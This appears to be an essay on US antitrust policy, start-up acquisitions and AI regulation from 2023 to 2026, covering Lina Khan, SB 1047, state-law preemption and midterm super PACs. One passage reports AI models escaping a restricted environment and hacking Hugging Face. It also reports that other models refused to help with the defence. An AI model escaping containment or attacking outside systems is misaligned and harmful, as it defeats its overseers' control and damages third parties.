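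Both sides have since argued over Figma. Adobe had agreed to buy it for $20 billion, and owed it a $1 billion fee when the deal collapsed in December 2023. Figma kept growing and listed in the summer of 2025 at a valuation of over $19 billion, which briefly rose to about $68 billion on the first day of trading. Khan claimed this as a vindication, although the Justice Department had handled the American investigation. Kanter told Semafor that his message to the investors who had complained was "You're welcome" (*'You're welcome'*, 2025). One of those investors was a16z, whose founders had protested against blocked sales, and it made money from the blocked sale of Figma.

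The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla accused Khan of claiming foresight about something obvious only in hindsight. Jing thinks he had a point, because one success is very little evidence about blocked deals in general. A share price from the first days of trading is also a weak measure. Critics can point to iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. In *'Trust Busting' Isn't Really About Monopoly Power*, jjmilt recounts that Amazon dropped its $1.7 billion purchase of the company under regulatory scrutiny, and that iRobot later laid off staff and filed for bankruptcy. iRobot was already in trouble when Amazon made its offer, so it is a poor guide to healthy start-ups, but for a struggling one a sale may be the only way out.

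The investors' main evidence is the fall in funding. CCIA (2025), a technology industry lobby, blamed enforcement for fewer sales, lower returns and more closures among small start-ups. Reason (2025), citing that study, reports that the share of start-up acquisitions made by 19 large companies fell from 3.4% to 0.9%, while American venture investment fell from nearly $250 billion in 2021 to around $125 billion in 2023. But 2021 was an abnormal year, with interest rates near zero. By 2024 funding had returned to roughly its 2019 level, and investors were backing about as many brand-new companies as before the pandemic.

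The valuation specialist Dan Gray offered another explanation in *Was Lina Khan to blame for the Tech M&A slowdown?* (2025), which Stoller's organisation published in Economic Populist. Gray argued that investors had paid such inflated prices during the boom that neither corporate buyers nor stock-market investors wanted the companies afterwards. This also explains why listings became scarce, which merger policy alone does not. It can't explain why Adobe, which was willing to pay fifty times Figma's revenue, had to abandon the purchase. Interest rates probably contributed more than Khan to the slump in funding, but the agencies contributed more to the loss of particular large sales.

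Companies also found ways around the rules. In March 2024 the founders of Inflection and most of its 70 employees left for Microsoft, which paid Inflection $650 million, mostly for a licence to its AI models. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire, and none of the parties reported it to the agencies as a merger, according to *Antitrust's Hydraulic Effects on Startups* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2026). Amazon and Google soon made similar deals. The big companies also took large stakes in AI start-ups without buying them outright. According to *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025), Google bought 39 companies in 2014 and only 3 in 2024, while its investments in other companies grew. Blocking sales did not bring more stock-market listings, and many start-ups stayed private for longer instead.

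### Antitrust under Trump

The change of regulators did not immediately increase the number of deals. Newcomer (2025), a venture capital newsletter, reported shortly before the year ended that sales of venture-backed start-ups in 2025 had totaled $174.5 billion, the most since 2021, but that there had been fewer sales than in 2024. Google tried a second time to buy Wiz, and the agencies allowed the deal.

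The courts gave the incumbents more than the new officials did. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta had not broken the law by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, in a case the FTC had brought during Trump's first term. Axios' *Pro Rata* noted that Big Tech's critics had long treated these purchases as the original sins of merger policy, and that Mark Zuckerberg might now feel freer to attempt others. The ruling rested on the narrower finding that Meta no longer had a monopoly, because TikTok now competed for the same users. Judge Mehta declined to break up Google in the search case it had lost in 2024. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Morgan's Monopoly Digest* (2025) said that many found his remedies weak. A separate decision on remedies for Google's advertising monopoly was then still pending.

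Gail Slater, a former adviser to Vance, took charge of the Antitrust Division in March 2025 with the votes of 78 senators. That July the Justice Department fired two of her senior deputies for "insubordination" after career lawyers had raised concerns about possible corruption, according to Raskin and Nadler (2026), two House Democrats. The dispute concerned lobbying over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of the network equipment maker Juniper. According to Economic Populist's *Weekly Rewind* (2026), when Slater later wanted to investigate a merger of the estate agents Compass and Anywhere, Compass hired the lobbyist Mike Davis, who reportedly got the investigation stopped. The administration forced Slater out on 12 February 2026.

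Stoller blamed corruption for Slater's firing. In *Big Business Has Pam Bondi Fire Trump's Antitrust Chief* he wrote that Attorney General Bondi and her deputy had overruled Slater for months, often at the request of Davis, whose clients included Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation. Live Nation's shares rose on news of the firing because investors expected the government to settle or drop its case against the company. Stoller had been hopeful about Vance in July 2024, but he called the firing "the final victory of corporate power and the Epstein class" within Trump's coalition.

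Stoller was also critical of Slater. "I have not been a fan of Gail Slater," he wrote on X, in a post that Common Dreams reproduced, adding that things had been bad under her and could get worse. His article says that she had achieved little, had been arrogant and had handled the department's internal politics badly. His charge of corruption is more credible because he was not defending a favourite, but superiors who disliked and distrusted her might have fired her without any lobbying. The overruled decisions are better evidence for his charge than the firing.

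"Final" may also be too strong. Semafor's *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers* noted that Mark Meador, a Trump appointee at the FTC, still wrote about the dangers of corporate power, and that some Republican senators opposed Netflix's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery.

### Whether start-ups or incumbents gained

The change of government helped start-ups that large companies were already bidding for, along with their investors. The benefit to a new company that hopes to compete with Google or Meta is much less clear. It may eventually sell for more, but its strongest rivals have kept the companies they bought and can buy more. Fewer start-ups were sold in 2025, which also suggests that most had not yet benefited from the easier conditions for acquisitions.

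Start-ups are also at a disadvantage when companies can win merger approval through lobbying. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained that start-ups "do not show up in Washington" the way big companies do. If approval depends on whom the buyer can hire, the companies that can spend the most on lobbyists have the advantage, both when they want to buy a start-up and when a start-up wants officials to stop a rival's purchase. Newcomer's *After Gail Slater’s Exit, Antitrust Hawks & Doves Can Agree on This* argued that people on either side of the antitrust debate should object to decisions that rest on friendships at the White House.

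Investors haven't won everything they wanted from Trump's FTC either. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine acquihires to see whether companies were using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). If he follows through, investors could lose the way of cashing out that they found while Khan was in charge.

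## Whether AI regulation protects the largest companies

In his essay on Kamala Harris of 23 July 2024, Stoller discussed AI in one sentence. He found it worrying that Harris had emphasised the "AI safety" frame with Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, because this frame "can be a way to advance pro-consolidation regulatory schemes". In other words, rules that politicians justify on safety grounds may leave a market with fewer and larger companies. He gave no example. Raimondo's department had set up an institute to test advanced AI models, but companies took part voluntarily, so his warning was about rules that the frame might lead to.

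Andreessen and Horowitz had complained about AI regulators eighteen days earlier in the Little Tech agenda, also without an example.

After the election, Andreessen told The Free Press and Ross Douthat that he and Horowitz had met senior White House staff in May 2024. By his account, the officials said that AI would belong to two or three large companies under close government control, with no place for start-ups. He also said they told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

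If Andreessen's account is accurate, some officials wanted the consolidation that Stoller feared. But he did not name them, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to promote competition in AI. On 30 July 2024, a week after Stoller's essay, an agency in Raimondo's department advised against restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Perhaps the officials were predicting that few companies could afford to train the largest models, and Andreessen thought they were describing a plan.

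Stoller and the investors mostly agree on how regulation can protect the largest companies. Some compliance costs, such as lawyers and audits, depend little on a company's size. If they come to $3 million a year, that is 15% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $20 million, but 0.03% for a company with sales of $10 billion. The large company can also afford staff to help officials draft the rule, and they will tend to suggest requirements that the company already meets. The rule may therefore hurt its rivals more than it hurts the company, which then benefits from the regulation even if it complains about it.

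Andreessen and Horowitz conclude that AI needs fewer rules. Stoller's essay does not support that conclusion, because he also praised Biden's new rules on airlines, shipping, junk fees and hearing aids there. The hearing-aid rule let shops sell the devices without a prescription, which opened the market to new sellers. Stoller objected to rules that consolidate a market, and he plainly thought other rules could open one up. Without any regulation, incumbents would also keep whatever power they already have over their customers.

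### Remedies for concentration in AI

Stoller's preferred rules for AI are less clear. A partial search of his writing found no set of proposed remedies and no essay on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He has discussed AI on Organized Money, his podcast with the journalist David Dayen. In *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, they asked two guests how companies finance their data centres and what might happen if the boom ends. Another guest, the writer Cory Doctorow, argued that AI should be a tool for workers and not a means of disciplining them, according to The American Prospect.

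In August 2026, Dayen and Stoller (2026) hosted the scientist Gary Marcus in *An AI Expert Explains the Hype* and went through regulatory ideas from his testimony to Congress. Marcus had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Such a review is close to what the Harris essay warned about, since only companies that could pay for it could release a model. Inviting Marcus does not commit Stoller to the idea.

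Other antimonopoly writers have been more specific. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, prefer a milder rule under which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could still sell applications but could not use prices, speed or quality of service to hinder start-ups that depend on their models and compete with their applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, think setting such rules in advance works better than suing afterwards. They thank Stoller for conversations, which is weak evidence that he agrees with them.

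These proposals would put most of their costs on the largest companies, so the usual capture argument does not apply. Start-ups could still lose funding. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, cite a PitchBook finding that corporate venture arms had supplied almost 90% of venture funding for AI companies so far that year. Nvidia, the chip designer, had put in $189 billion. Much of this money probably went to a few giant developers, but a ban on such investments would remove the richest backers from the market.

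The antimonopoly objection to this money is that it ties the developers to Big Tech. According to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI developers, the developers spend the money on their investors' cloud services, and the investors book that spending as revenue. Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic. Stoller has shown interest in this kind of financing, but the proposal to use antitrust law against it is not his.

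### California's SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a good test of the capture argument because its drafters tried to spare small developers. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. A company that adapted someone else's covered model was covered only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Covered developers would have had to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued those that did not.

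For a small start-up, the $3 million in the example above would therefore have been zero. a16z still opposed the bill, with an argument that did not depend on compliance costs. Many start-ups build on open-weight models that larger companies release for free. Those companies cannot control what strangers do with a released model, so they might stop releasing models if they might be liable for the results. Start-ups would then have to pay OpenAI or Google for access.

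This is a serious objection, though the drafters had partly addressed it. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's own control, and the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. It is unclear how much the remaining risk would have deterred Meta, then the main American source of open-weight models.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which suggests that they did not expect it to protect them, although companies sometimes oppose in public what they could accept in private. Anthropic said, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, a month after he and a16z's founders had endorsed Trump.

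Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, so the exemption that addressed the complaint about start-ups became a reason to reject the bill. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish updates on their security protocols and protects employees who report risks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*.

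### Rules that favour incumbents and still reduce danger

People who worry about AI's dangers can accept the whole capture argument and still want regulation. Drug trials are so expensive that many small companies sell their discoveries to large ones, yet hardly anyone would let companies sell untested drugs to increase competition. Whether a rule is worth the lost competition depends on how large the danger is and how much the rule reduces it, neither of which is part of the capture argument.

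In August 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of regulated industries thrive. That is true, but it would not satisfy Stoller, because an industry can thrive with only three companies in it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* rightly argues that Amodei's financial interest is a reason for scepticism, but that interest does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

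An incident in July 2026 gave both sides evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its newest models had escaped from a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI cited this as a reason for safety regulation, and the attack does support stricter control of the most capable models. But Weber and Renbarger report that when Hugging Face tried to counter the attack, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help because of their safeguards, and its security team turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The refusals show the danger of depending on two suppliers.

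The conflict is sharper when companies want to cooperate on safety. Rivals might make AI safer by agreeing to develop it more slowly, but agreements between rivals to hold anything back are suspect under antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way of structuring safety talks. Their argument is the closest recent one to Stoller's 2024 warning.

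### State laws and Trump's own restrictions

a16z has campaigned since then for preemption. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, gives the best reason why a start-up might agree. With more than 1,000 AI measures pending across the country, he expected a patchwork of laws that would harm new businesses and competition. Fifty sets of rules do multiply a fixed cost. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* answers that the costs are modest and "trivial for trillion dollar companies", which helps the case for state laws less than it seems to, because the capture argument begins from the same point.

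The incumbents wanted preemption too. Lawfare quotes a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM and a16z were urging Washington to adopt national rules that would rein in the states. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* ranks a16z and Meta among the most aggressive actors. Little Tech's champions and Big Tech were allies on this question, which counts against the claim that state rules protect Big Tech. The incumbents may simply have preferred no rules to rules they could afford, or expected to have more influence over one government than over fifty.

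In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. They cut the period to five years, added exceptions and tied the ban to broadband funding, according to LawAI, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. House Republicans and Trump revived the idea that November (Alvarez, 2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directs the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws, according to CyberWire. The order did not replace those laws with a federal framework, so companies faced fewer rules but also less certainty about which ones would survive.

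Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) described a choice between the freedom of "a few near-monopolies" to profit and the freedom of citizens to demand protection. Stoller's view has to be inferred from the Harris essay, where he predicted that his movement would turn "to the states for help" if Washington became softer on monopoly. A federal ban on state laws would close off that route for AI.

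Musk's company xAI brought the first successful challenge, suing Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). State legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

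But the administration also restricted AI companies itself. Anthropic went to court in a dispute with the Department of War and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, Zvi reports in *AI #162*. Some weeks later the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* describes later White House moves to block releases as opaque and unpredictable. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls Trump a "decel", slang for someone who wants AI to slow down.

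The headline oversimplifies, since the same president was attacking state rules. Still, Andreessen had complained about officials who meant to control a few AI companies directly, and by 2026 the president he had backed was doing some of that. These restrictions fell on a leading developer, not on start-ups. But informal control may still suit large companies better than a written law, because a start-up can tell from a $100 million threshold that it is exempt but cannot easily find out what the White House will object to next.

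### The midterm campaign

a16z and OpenAI backed super PACs that set out to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promoted them, as Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported in July. Anthropic was paying for the other side, and doubled its contribution to a super PAC that favours regulation. By late October the industry's committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

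Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats that their candidates were always going to win. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races with a result the day after the election, and the industries' side had lost nine. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The AI committees' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and the pro-regulation group Public First claimed "a crushing blow", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

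Most of the Republicans the AI committees backed lost, but Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, and many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway. The results show that the money could not save candidates in a bad year, but not that voters were choosing a policy on AI. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, notes that the committees could still boast of going undefeated in the safe races, and the winners of those seats will vote on AI bills too.

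### Start-ups and Chinese open-weight models

The best example for the capture argument came in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones at about a third of the price, and promised to publish its weights. The Trump administration said it would investigate whether Moonshot had copied Anthropic's models by training on their outputs, and Anthropic's head of policy called on the government to act. OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that he expected officials to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that used Chinese models. It was unclear whether he was recommending this or only predicting it.

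More than 200 start-ups and investors, including leaders from Y Combinator and the software company Replit, responded by forming the Little Tech Alliance, which began by writing to the administration to oppose any ban. Barry McCardel, who runs the start-up Hex, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "bad faith regulatory capture". The companies that stood to gain were asking for government action that would have directly harmed start-ups, which had not been true of SB 1047. The request might still have had merit, since Chinese models may carry risks and Moonshot may have copied Anthropic's work.

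Even so, the dispute divided companies that sell access to expensive models from companies that buy it, rather than large companies from small ones. Nvidia and Meta took the start-ups' side, as did Sacks. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Meta would rather that no rival controlled the market for models.

When DeepSeek, an earlier Chinese model, startled investors in early 2025, Andreessen called it "A.I.'s Sputnik moment". Lina Khan (2025), in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, called it a canary in the coal mine, a warning about what happens to American technology without enough competition. She and the start-ups of 2026 would both rather see American companies compete with cheap models than have the government shield them, though she would also want antitrust enforcement at home.

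### The bills in Congress

The White House's unpredictable interventions have made both parties more willing to legislate, according to Out of Control. Preemption remains the obstacle, partly because people disagree about what a bill would preempt. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock called the preemption in the proposed Great American AI Act "sweeping", while Out of Control describes it as extremely narrow.

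Three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, as Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This bill comes closest to what Stoller and a16z both warned about in 2024, because companies would have to spend time and money on approval before a model earned anything. Its effect would depend largely on which models count as advanced.

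The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for harm their models cause others through unintended actions. Liability requires less paperwork in advance, which should suit small companies, but a single large judgment could bankrupt a start-up and would barely affect Google's finances.
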